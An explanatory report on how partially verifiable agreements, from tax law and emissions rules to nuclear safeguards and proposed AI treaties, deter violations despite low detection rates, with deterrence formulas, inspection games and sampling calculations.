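# How Partially Verifiable Agreements Constrain Behavior When Most Violations Go Undetected

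## What partially verifiable agreements are and how undetected violations are counted

A partially verifiable agreement is a commitment, such as a treaty, law, contract or pledge, whose violations are detected only some of the time. Most large sets of rules are of this kind, because nobody has the resources to watch every party constantly and many parties would refuse to allow it. Some of these agreements collapse, but others hold for decades even though inspectors seldom look and miss many violations when they do.

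Income tax in the United States is a familiar case. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns in fiscal year 2025, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026). It started about 307,000 audits of individuals that year, by the official figures that Taxgirl (2026) reports, or roughly one for every 530 returns. Yet the IRS (2024) projects that taxpayers paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. (This is still the latest figure. The IRS has delayed the update due in fall 2025, as Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* notes.)

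Part of the explanation is probably that some people pay out of a sense of duty, whatever the risk. The audit rate is also a poor guide to the risk of being caught. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the agency also matches tax returns by computer against records from employers and other payers, and it closed 987,460 such cases in fiscal 2025. The 85% is itself an estimate, because it depends on a guess about how much unpaid tax went undetected.

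### Who checks what

Tax authorities compare a self-report (a statement by the regulated party about its own conduct) with third-party reports (records of the same conduct from someone else, such as an employer or bank). Environmental agencies also rely on self-reports from factories and oil companies, which measure or estimate their own emissions. Officials visit some of the sites or compare the reports with readings from aircraft and satellites. Employers check samples of the work, supervise some of it and hear complaints about the rest. They can often dismiss someone on less evidence than a court would require.

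Arms control has the most elaborate machinery. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how it works for nuclear weapons:

- States that have promised not to build them declare their nuclear material. International inspectors measure it and sometimes investigate suspect sites elsewhere.
- The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tracked each other's weapons by satellite. Under some treaties they also exchanged lists of weapons and let the other side's inspectors check them on site.
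- For bans on nuclear tests, some 300 sensor stations pick up the waves and particles that an explosion gives off.

AI agreements could include rules on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. These rules would require parties to declare their hardware and keep training below agreed limits. Rules on safety tests would require developers to check models for dangerous abilities, report the results truthfully and act on them. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks on an objective benchmark. Deployment rules would require developers to withhold some models, or to release and use them only with agreed safeguards. Some of these rules would be easier for inspectors to check than others, because a large data center is a building that draws a lot of power,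 while a carelessly run safety test may leave very little trace.

### From violation to consequence

Five steps must succeed before a violator faces consequences. Someone must look in the right place (inspection), notice something inconsistent with compliance (detection), and connect it to a particular party (attribution). The evidence must then convince whoever decides the matter (proof), and that person or body must act on it (response). If each step succeeds four times out of five once the previous step has succeeded, only about a third of violations lead to a response.

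The later steps can be harder than the early ones. In *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass divides the process somewhat differently, into monitoring, information processing, analysis, identification, evaluation and response, and argues that political judgment matters more at each successive stage. His example is SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which forbade modifying a missile so that its throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, changed by more than 5%. Krass suggests that observers might be able to establish a change of that size with only about 50% confidence, so they could see a missile test clearly and still not know whether it broke the treaty.

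Governments may draw different conclusions even from good evidence. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements, but SIPRI recounts that the Reagan administration emphatically rejected SALT on the basis of the same evidence.

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a finding of violation against a party that complied. Inspectors can reduce false alarms at any stage by requiring stronger evidence before they react, but they then miss more real violations. SIPRI treats this trade-off as unavoidable. A false accusation can do serious damage in a treaty between rivals.

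The strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than he loses by being found out. The losses he considered included bad world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, and military measures that restore the earlier balance or go beyond it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called the question of what follows detection the fundamental one about compliance with arms control.

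### Audit rates and detection probabilities

Inspectors can miss violations at the sites they visit, so the chance of detection can be lower than the chance of inspection. In a hypothetical example, an agency oversees 1,000 chemical plants and visits 50 of them each month, chosen at random. Its audit rate, the share of parties or sites it inspects in a period, is 5% a month. Each visit covers only the current month, and an inspector who visits a cheating plant finds that month's violation 40% of the time. The detection probability per act is therefore 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

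Suppose a plant cheats once a month for five years, for a total of 60 violations. If the chance of detection each month is independent of the other months, the chance that all 60 go undetected is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. So the chance that at least one violation is detected is about 70%, even though each one had a 98% chance of going undetected.

That figure depends heavily on the details:

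- Suppose the 40% reflects differences between plants. At 60% of the cheating plants the violation runs through a hidden pipe that no inspector ever finds, and at the others an inspector always finds it. The average probability per act is still 2%, but the probability over five years drops to 38%, and no number of further visits would lift it above 40%.
- Suppose instead that a supplier sends the agency sales records that expose half of all violations. The audit rate is still 5%. The detection probability per act is now about 51%, and a five-year campaign is almost certain to fail.

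Tax violations can be detected without an audit, and an audit can miss them. An employee who leaves wages off a return will very probably be caught without an audit, because the employer has already reported them. *Tax Compliance and Enforcement* (Slemrod, 2018) puts the detection probability for such income close to one in most countries. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the richest 0.01% of US taxpayers were audited far more often than most taxpayers, with about 17% of them audited each year between 2007 and 2013. But auditors in that period almost never found money hidden in offshore accounts, at least in the random audits the paper examines.

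### Deterrence and assurance

An agreement's purpose determines how much detection it needs. Deterrence depends on whether a party would gain from cheating. Assurance is the other parties' confidence that no successful violation is under way, and it depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed.

An agreement can deter most violations even if it would miss most of those that occur. Suppose a violator has a 20% chance of being caught and would then lose ten times what it hoped to gain. A party that weighs the risk against the gain will comply. But a party that cheats anyway, because it is reckless, desperate or convinced it can outwit the inspectors, has an 80% chance of escaping detection. A tax authority can tolerate this because one successful evader hardly changes total revenue, but a country whose rival might be building a secret arsenal may not be able to.

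Assurance also depends on how likely a rival was to attempt cheating in the first place, so better deterrence improves assurance by making attempts rarer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating. If inspectors who would detect half of such cheating find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If they would detect 90% of it, the chance falls to about 1%.

Arms control writers have long distinguished these purposes. Chayes (2006) calls them reassurance and deterrence, and holds that they have worked very differently since the end of the Cold War. SIPRI points out that they can conflict. A system built to catch everything produces so many ambiguous findings that confidence suffers, and one built mainly to reassure leads to complacency and encourages parties to stretch the limits. SIPRI concludes that a workable system should aim to detect militarily significant violations in time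 for an appropriate response. A violation is significant if it is large enough to change the outcome that the agreement protects, and detection is timely if a response can still take away the violation's benefit.

Baker argues that weak verification of AI treaties deters less cheating, stops fewer of those who do cheat, and gives honest parties a reason to defect before someone else does. This assumes that the parties can tell the verification is weak and do not much trust each other. Both assumptions seem plausible for rival states.

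### Counting violations that nobody caught

Anyone who claims that an agreement holds needs to estimate how many violations inspectors missed. Scaling up from the violations they caught does not work. Slemrod explains that treating tax audit results as typical would exaggerate evasion, because auditors mostly choose returns that look suspicious. Researchers have three main methods to avoid this problem, and each has its own bias.

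Random audits are the most systematic way to count undetected violations. The IRS examines a random sample of roughly 13,000 returns a year, with extra weight on high earners and the self-employed. The sample is representative, but auditors still miss some unreported income. Guyton and colleagues calculate that for tax years 2006 to 2013, auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income, while the official estimate was 11%. The difference comes from a statistical correction based on the variation in how much examiners find. Well over half of the official figure is therefore an estimate of what auditors missed. The correction is reasonable, but it can do little to account for income that every examiner misses.

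Offshore accounts seem to have been such a blind spot. Guyton and colleagues identified 98 people who entered a disclosure program for hidden offshore assets after a random audit in which IRS staff had examined their reporting of foreign accounts. The examiners had flagged fewer than five of them. The sample is small, and it somewhat overstates the failure because anyone an auditor caught had less reason to join the program later. Stronger evidence that random audits miss evasion comes from the top 0.01% by reported income. Ordinary targeted audits alone found unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05%.

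Researchers can also measure conduct directly, without relying on the regulated party, as they do with methane from oil and gas production. Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field* reports that readings from the satellite MethaneSAT put emissions in the Permian Basin, the largest US oil field, at 410 metric tons an hour, against 104 in the official US inventory. The difference doesn't by itself show concealment. Bloomberg's *Methane from Oil and Gas Are Worse Than Reported to UN* explains that countries calculate their reports to the UN from standard factors for how much equipment normally leaks, and a party can apply these honestly and still be badly wrong. Official estimates can also be too high. Carbon Mapper reports measured emissions about three times the government estimate across six US regions, and well below it in some others. A regional total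 also doesn't identify the company responsible or establish that anyone broke a rule.

When economists have nothing physical to measure, they look for indirect evidence. In a classic study that Slemrod describes, Pissarides and Weber found that the self-employed spent more on food, relative to reported income, than employees did. This implies that the self-employed understate their income, but only if both groups spend similarly on food at the same true income.

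The last method is to wait for violations to surface through confessions, leaks or a later crackdown, and then check what inspectors had concluded about the same parties at the time. This can reveal kinds of violations that no audit would find, but it gives only a lower bound, and those who come forward may differ from those who stay hidden. When the US government began pursuing offshore evasion, 31,752 taxpayers who newly reported accounts in tax havens between 2009 and 2011 disclosed $124 billion. Guyton and colleagues estimate that this was only about 12% of the wealth Americans were concealing in 2007. They have to make assumptions about the rest, and depending on those assumptions, counting sophisticated evasion raises the top 1%'s share of all unreported income by 9 to 33 percentage points.

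The arms control record rests largely on this last kind of evidence. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties, which is encouraging, but the record would not include a violation that stayed secret. An earlier, weaker system of nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Outsiders can count those failures only because the hidden programs later came to light. Estimates of smuggled AI chips have the same weakness insofar as they start from cases that became public.

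## When a small chance of being caught is enough to deter

The deterrence threshold is the lowest detection probability at which a violation no longer pays. The simplest way to calculate it is to assume a risk-neutral party, meaning one that cares only about its average gain or loss, and to assume that this party knows its real chance of being caught. (Many parties misjudge that chance, so the level that deters them in practice may be higher or lower.)

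### Two formulas

Suppose a factory saves an amount G by dumping waste illegally. With probability p, inspectors find out a year later and the factory pays a fine F. It keeps the money it saved either way, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pF. Complying brings zero. Dumping therefore stops paying when G − pF ≤ 0, which means:

p ≥ G/F

A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter a factory from a violation if the fine is ten times the gain. If the fine is smaller than the gain, even certain detection would not deter it, because the factory would still profit after paying the fine.

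Now take a smuggler. If customs officers find his cargo they seize it, so he never gets the gain, and he also suffers a further loss L, such as a fine and the boat. He gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, for an average of (1 − p)G − pL. Smuggling stops paying when:

p ≥ G/(G + L)

*Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) uses this form for arms control and environmental agreements. The form suits cases where discovery prevents the violator from achieving its aim.

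The formulas agree if F includes the value of the surrendered gain, so that F = G + L. Otherwise they can give very different answers, especially when penalties are small:

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Threshold if the violator keeps the gain | Threshold if detection removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None (violating always pays) | 83% |
| 0.75 | None (violating always pays) | 57% |
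| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

If an employer underpays its staff and would have to pay no more than the missing wages after a complaint, its L is zero, so only certain detection would deter it.

In both formulas, p is the chance that the violator is penalized, so it excludes violations that inspectors detect but nobody punishes. The gain, the penalty and the probability must also cover the same period of conduct. The chemical plant in the earlier example ran a 2% risk for each month of cheating. To deter the plant, the penalty for a month's violation would have to be 49 times what the plant saved that month, or about four years' worth of savings.

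### Crime and taxes

Economists were slow to treat lawbreaking as this kind of calculation. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money elsewhere. In his model, offenders keep the gain even if convicted, so an offense worth Y, with a probability p of conviction and a punishment f, brings Y − pf on average.

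Becker's main question was how much enforcement a society should buy. He added up the harm from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, then looked for the probability of conviction p and the punishment f that minimize the total. The answer usually leaves some offenses undeterred, because the police and courts needed to push p close to 1 would cost more than they save. Fines are much cheaper than police because someone else receives what the offender pays, so society loses little beyond the expense of collecting them. A risk-neutral offender is deterred equally by a 20% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 2% chance of a $10,000 fine. Taken literally, this reasoning favors very large fines that the authorities seldom impose.

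In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the model to tax evasion. In the version that Slemrod sets out, a taxpayer chooses how much tax to evade. If the authorities catch her, which happens with probability p, she pays the tax plus a penalty equal to a share s of it. Each dollar of evaded tax therefore gains her a dollar with probability 1 − p and costs her s dollars with probability p, so evasion pays on average whenever p is below 1/(1 + s). A penalty of 20% of the evaded tax deters a risk-neutral taxpayer only if the detection probability is above 83%. A penalty of 75% lowers that threshold to 57%.

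*Explaining Tax Compliance* (Alm 1996) gives the US penalty for fraudulent evasion as 75%, at a time when the IRS audited fewer than 1% of individual returns. If only the expected penalty mattered, nearly everyone would cheat. Alm concluded that fear of punishment cannot fully explain why most people pay, but the audit rate also greatly understates the risk of being caught hiding wages that employers report.

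The threshold is lower if bigger violations are easier to find. For a taxpayer deciding whether to evade a little more, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, multiply the usual threshold by 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the percentage by which the detection probability rises when evasion grows by 1%. Suppose that evading $1,000 in tax carries a 30% risk of detection, evading $1,100 carries a 36% risk, and the penalty is 20% of the tax evaded. The expected profit is $640 from the smaller amount and about $625 from the larger one. The taxpayer is better off stopping at $1,000, even though her risk is far below the usual threshold of 83%, because evading another $100 makes her more likely to be caught for the whole amount. For the same reason, someone who faces no penalty might still declare part of her income.

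This affects how much people cheat more than whether they start. It would be more useful for a rule that is only worth breaking on a large scale, such as a ban on building a whole weapons program, than for a tax.

### Attitudes to risk

Most people dislike large gambles, but this hardly lowers the threshold for small violations. Slemrod notes that even a risk-averse taxpayer will evade some tax as long as evasion pays on average, because a small enough gamble involves very little risk. Risk aversion mostly limits how much people evade.

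Risk aversion matters much more for violations that are large and all-or-nothing. Suppose the owner of a firm has $100 million and values wealth on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. If a violation would gain her $1 million if undetected and lose her $9 million if caught, the chance of being caught needed to deter her is about 9.5%, close to the risk-neutral 10%. If the stakes are $10 million and $90 million, the ratio is the same but the threshold falls to 4%. Large public companies may be less cautious than this, and Slemrod thinks they should arguably behave as if they were risk-neutral.

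Some violators may even like risk. Becker showed that a 1% rise in the chance of conviction deters such people more than a 1% rise in the punishment, while the opposite holds for people who dislike risk. Because judges commonly held that certainty of punishment mattered more than severity, Becker inferred that offenders on the whole prefer risk. *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance* (2011) reports a similar pattern for businesses under competition and consumer law, where the probability of enforcement mattered more than the size of the sanction. But firms might show this pattern without preferring risk, because they discount a severe penalty that lies years away or doubt that a court would ever impose it.

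### Why penalties cannot rise without limit

*Blue Water Crime*, a study of fisheries enforcement, calls the policy of low detection and high penalties impractical, and adds that the model behind it doesn't explain the evidence very well. In theory, with a fine of 1,000 times the gain, a 0.1% chance of being caught would be enough to deter, so frequent inspections would seem unnecessary.

A fine cannot take more than the violator has. If a company with $20 million in assets stands to gain $10 million from a violation, the worst a court can do is take back the gain and seize everything else. The chance of being caught must then be at least 33% to deter the company, and a larger legal fine won't lower that threshold. Authorities can threaten individuals with prison as well, but Becker points out that prison generally costs society more than it costs the prisoner, because society has to pay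 for guards and buildings. It is also less effective on impatient people, since most of the punishment lies in the future.

Officials may also refuse to impose a penalty that seems out of proportion, so a harsher law can reduce p. Danish tax examiners can fine people for attempted fraud, but Kleven and colleagues report that they rarely do, because they find it hard to distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. Extreme penalties for small violations also remove the reason to avoid larger ones. A fishing crew that would lose its boat over one illegal crate has little reason not to fill the hold with illegal catch.

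False alarms set a limit of their own. Suppose that inspectors wrongly accuse a complying party with probability α, and that each accusation costs it an amount K. Complying is then worth −αK instead of zero, which makes it less attractive compared with cheating. From the payoffs that Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use for such cases, it follows that deterrence now requires:

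p ≥ (G + αK)/(G + L)

Avenhaus and Krieger assume that investigators eventually clear up every false alarm, so a false alarm harms an innocent party less than detection harms a cheater. If investigators can't do this, and the innocent suffer the same penalty as the guilty, deterrence requires a higher chance of detection. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a penalty of nine times the gain from cheating, the required chance rises from 10% to 14.5%. Increasing the penalty to 99 times the gain lowers it only to about 6%, instead of 1%, and no penalty can bring it below 5%. With the larger penalty, a party that never cheats expects to lose nearly five times what it could gain by cheating undetected, so it would probably leave a voluntary agreement.

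Penalties are weakest between sovereign states. No court can fine a great power, so its loss depends on what other governments choose to do, and measures such as trade sanctions or rearmament also cost them. A government that expects the others to back down will treat L as small whatever they have threatened. It may also think G is enormous, for example if it believes breaking an AI pause would give it a decisive lead.

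States differ in these respects, which makes it hard to choose one detection probability for all of them. If one state would lose nine times its gain if caught and another would lose only as much as it gained, their thresholds are 10% and 50%. Avenhaus and Krieger recount that administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, tried to set a common figure anyway. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". He seems to have been right, at least about deterrence, but a common figure can still be useful for assurance.

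### When the inspector also chooses

So far p has been a fixed number. But inspections cost money, and an agency that expects everyone to comply will be tempted to skip them. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which both the inspector and the inspected party choose what to do.

In the simplest version, an agency decides each month whether to inspect a plant, and the plant decides at the same time whether to violate. An inspection costs $1 million and always catches a violation before it does any damage. An undetected violation does $10 million of damage. The plant gains $2 million if it gets away with the violation and loses $8 million if it doesn't. In millions of dollars, the outcomes are:

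| | Plant complies | Plant violates |
|---|---|---|
| Agency inspects | Agency −1, plant 0 | Agency −1, plant −8 |
| Agency does not inspect | Agency 0, plant 0 | Agency −10, plant +2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the plant always complies, the agency saves money by not inspecting. Without inspections, the plant violates, so the agency wants to inspect. The plant then goes back to complying, and the cycle repeats.

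In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own behavior alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to act unpredictably. The agency inspects just often enough that the plant is indifferent between complying and violating, which is the threshold from before, 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. The plant violates just often enough that the agency is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspection costs $1 million and saves $10 million if there is a violation, so the plant violates 10% of the time.

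The 10% violation rate does not depend on the plant's gains or losses. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the general case, where the equilibrium violation rate also depends only on the inspector's payoffs and the inspection rate depends only on the violator's.

A larger penalty therefore reduces how often the agency inspects, but not how often the plant violates. Suppose a new law doubles the plant's loss to $16 million. The agency now needs to inspect only 11% of the time to keep the plant indifferent, and in equilibrium it does so. The plant still violates 10% of the time, but the agency catches fewer violations, so successful ones rise from 8% of months to nearly 9%. The agency is no better off, because the extra damage exactly offsets what it saves on inspections. Cheaper inspections would help more. If an inspection cost half as much, the plant would violate only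 5% of the time, although some violations would persist as long as inspections cost anything.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* reaches the related conclusion that a higher fine can increase crime. At any given level of monitoring, a higher fine reduces crime. But it also leaves the enforcer with fewer levels of monitoring that it can put into practice, and this second effect can outweigh the first. That can't happen in Becker's model, because the authorities set the fine and the chance of detection independently.

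How much this matters outside the model depends on whether inspectors cut back when they expect compliance. A tax authority with a shrinking budget might, but the IAEA has less freedom to do so because its member states agree on inspections and fund them in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore leave the cost of inspecting out of the inspector's payoffs and treat the number of inspections as given. In their games where inspectors check items for clear signs of tampering, such as broken seals, the inspected party complies if the threat is strong enough and cheats if it isn't. It randomizes between the two only in borderline cases.

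### Committing to a published rate

The agency can escape the penalty paradox by committing in advance to an inspection rate. Suppose it announces that it will inspect in 21% of months and lets a public random draw decide which ones. The plant would now lose $100,000 on average by violating, so it complies every month. The agency spends an average of $210,000 a month on inspections and suffers no damage. In the equilibrium without commitment, it lost $1 million a month despite inspecting almost as often. The difference is that the plant can no longer count on the agency to inspect less once violations become rare.

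Higher penalties also become useful again. If the loss were $16 million, the agency could publish a rate of 12% and still get full compliance, at little more than half the cost.

Von Stengel traces this result to work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. Only the inspector can use this approach, because the plant could not realistically announce its violations in advance. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extend the idea to inspections that sometimes produce false alarms. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspected party that knows the procedure in advance will still comply.

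The promise to inspect is hard to keep once the plant complies, because inspections then find nothing and whoever pays for them will see an easy way to save money. If the plant expects cuts, the announcement will do little to deter it. Von Stengel's inspector therefore decides when to inspect using something like a roulette wheel, with odds that others can check. A budget or treaty quota that the agency cannot change by itself would serve a similar purpose, but a quota can run out. In von Stengel's version with many periods, the inspected party can count the visits, so it complies while any remain and violates as often as it can after the last one.

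The published inspection rate must also allow for violations that inspectors miss. If each visit finds only 40% of violations, as in the earlier chemical plant example, the agency has to visit in more than half of all months to raise the detection probability above 20%. If each visit finds only 15%, even monthly visits would not deter this plant, and the agency would need better inspections or a larger penalty.

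## How repeated and sampled checks add up

A violator who has to escape detection many times is much more likely to be caught than one who has to escape it once. The chemical plant in the earlier example faced only a 2% risk of detection each month, yet inspectors would probably catch it within five years.

### Repeated checks

Let p be the chance that a single check detects a violation, so that the check misses it with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that n checks all miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

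P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen P, which is ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p), rounded up:

| Detection probability per check | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Going from 90% to 99% takes about as many checks as reaching 90% in the first place.

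The n in the formula is the number of chances to detect a violation, which can differ from the number of illegal acts because one act may leave a trace that inspectors can find for months. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) bases such calculations on how often inspectors perform a check and how long the evidence lasts. Suppose inspectors visit a site on one random day each quarter. If the evidence disappears after a week, the chance that a visit falls in that week is only about 8%. If it lasts half a year, at least one visit is certain to fall in that time.

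### Sampling many sites

Now suppose that r out of N sites are in violation, and inspectors pick n of the N at random. The first violating site escapes a visit with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), because one unvisited site is already accounted for, and so on. Multiplying the r fractions gives the chance that all of them escape. When r is small compared with N, the fractions are nearly equal, and the chance of visiting at least one violating site is roughly:

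P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^r

With 1,000 sites, this works out as follows:

| Sites in violation | Chance that 50 visits include at least one | Visits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 900 |
| 5 | 23% | about 370 |
| 10 | 40% | about 205 |
| 50 | 93% | about 45 |

If 5% of sites are in violation, about 45 visits are enough whether there are 1,000 sites or 10,000. But if a violator needs only one site, inspectors have to visit 90% of them for a 90% chance, so the cost grows with the size of the industry. Random sampling is therefore good at showing that a practice isn't widespread, and poor at showing that nobody anywhere is doing it. (Inspectors can improve on this by choosing targets instead of sampling at random.)

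### What breaks the arithmetic

**Checks can fail together.** Suppose six monitoring systems would each detect a violation 70% of the time. If they are independent, all six will miss fewer than one violation in a thousand. But if there is also a 10% chance that the violator can defeat all six at once, for example through an informant among the inspectors, the chance of detection drops to just under 90%. Adding more systems with the same weakness would not raise it above 90%.

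AI verification may have this weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The technical layers share some security problems because they depend on hardware and software that a hostile supplier could have tampered with. All three also focus on AI chips, so they would fail together if a violator could train a powerful model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. Baker and colleagues expect the other three layers to remain useful in that case, since such a network would probably need many accomplices.

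Measurements have a similar problem. Weighing a container 100 times averages out random errors, but a scale that reads 2% too high will do so every time.

If a violation needs only one act and that act leaves no lasting trace, n is 1 and the detection probability stays at p, however long the agreement lasts.

**Violators learn.** Suppose the chemical plant's monthly risk of detection starts at 2% but halves each year as its managers work out when inspectors come and what they look at. The chance of detection over five years is then about 37% instead of 70%, and it would stay below 39% however long the violation continued. Inspectors also learn, so the monthly risk could rise instead. Random timing helps because it gives violators less to learn.

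**Inspectors can visit a violating site and miss the violation.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites are in violation and inspectors visit 50 sites at random. If they have a 40% chance of detecting the violation at each violating site they visit, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one, compared with 93% for perfect inspectors. Even visiting every site would give only a 40% chance of catching a single violator. With ten violators, the chance of catching at least one would be more than 99%, unless they all use a method that no inspector can find, like the hidden pipe in the earlier example.

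### Nuclear safeguards as a sampling problem

The IAEA's safeguards check that states are not using civilian nuclear material for weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* (2017) describes their aim as the timely detection of the diversion of a significant quantity of this material. Each part of that aim is quantified.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during production. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

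Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state that empties whole cans has to empty at least four to obtain 8 kg. The IAEA calculates how many cans to check with the formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of cans, β is the highest acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of cans the state would have to tamper with. This is the sampling approximation from above, solved for n. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). For this store, they require checking 6, 16 and 44 cans respectively. Los Alamos notes that material of higher strategic value gets a higher detection probability.

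The state could instead take 80 grams from every can. Every can in the sample would be 4% short, but a quick radiation check would pass them all. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick methods that reveal empty cans and precise ones that reveal small shortages. The detection probability it achieves can still be lower than the one it selected, because the formula assumes perfect measurements. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* adds that the standard derivation assumes that all items have the same mass and that the state takes the same amount from each item it tampers with. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a simulation that IAEA and US researchers built to estimate the detection probabilities that inspections actually achieve.

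Large plants that process loose material are harder to check than stores of sealed cans. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 0.3%, the uncertainty is 24 kg, or three significant quantities. A state that removes a little at a time could hide the loss inside that margin, although inspectors can look for a trend over several years.

Critics argue that the significant quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb takes 3 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the maker's skill. If 4 kg is enough, the state needs to empty only two cans, and the chance that a sample of 44 includes at least one of them falls from 91% to about 69%.

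The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for either material in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Patrick Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA lacks the resources to keep to this schedule at every facility.

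Detection also depends on access. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives one month as the goal for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. When that report came out in November 2025, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for five months, following the Israeli and US attacks in June. The stock included about 441 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. A year later Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). With no inspections, n is zero, so the detection probability is zero under any sampling plan. Other states can still see that the inspectors are not getting in. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers can presume a violation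 from a refusal to cooperate, though a state may have other reasons to keep people away from a site after an attack.

### From declared items to whole states

N includes only the items a state has declared, so a secret plant cannot turn up in the sample. Iraq exploited this gap and nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker says this is why governments greatly strengthened the system.

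The IAEA used to base the frequency and thoroughness of its inspections mainly on the type of facility and the material in it. It now plans inspections for each state as a whole. Analysts list the plausible ways the state could acquire one significant quantity of weapon-usable material. One way is to divert used fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden site.

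The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the latest version of the method. Analysts estimate whether a path would take up to two years, two to five, or longer. They set a detection goal for the whole path, with higher goals for short paths and for those involving sensitive material or processes. Then they give each step its own target and choose inspections to meet it. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied this version to 45 states, all with good safeguards records. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

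The chances of detecting each step of a path combine as they do for repeated checks. If inspectors would detect the three steps above with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the checks are independent, they have a 72% chance of detecting at least one. They can therefore put most of their effort into whichever step is easiest to detect. Inspectors have no list of hidden steps to sample from, so the IAEA relies on visits beyond the usual inspection points and on analysis of other information about the state. The probabilities for those steps presumably rest much more on judgment than the ones for cans in a store.

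### The weakest route

A violator needs only one path but has to complete every step of it. Better checks on one path therefore don't stop a violator who takes another. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's probability of detecting a violation is about the same as its probability on the path where detection is least likely.

They divide violations of AI rules into four routes. A developer could lie about what it did with its declared computing power, report it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it broke a rule, leave some uses of a declared data center out of its reports, or build a hidden data center. Suppose inspectors would detect these violations with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%, respectively. The regime's detection probability is then about 30%, because a developer can choose the route least likely to be detected, and raising the 95% to 99% would not change that.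 The later section on compute discusses how high the figure for hidden data centers could go.

The rule depends on Baker and colleagues' assumption that the violator is rational and wants above all to avoid detection. A violator might accept a greater risk of detection if a hidden data center costs far more than misusing a declared one. The rule also assumes that the violator knows which of the four routes is least likely to be detected. A violator that picked one at random would face an average detection risk of about 76%.

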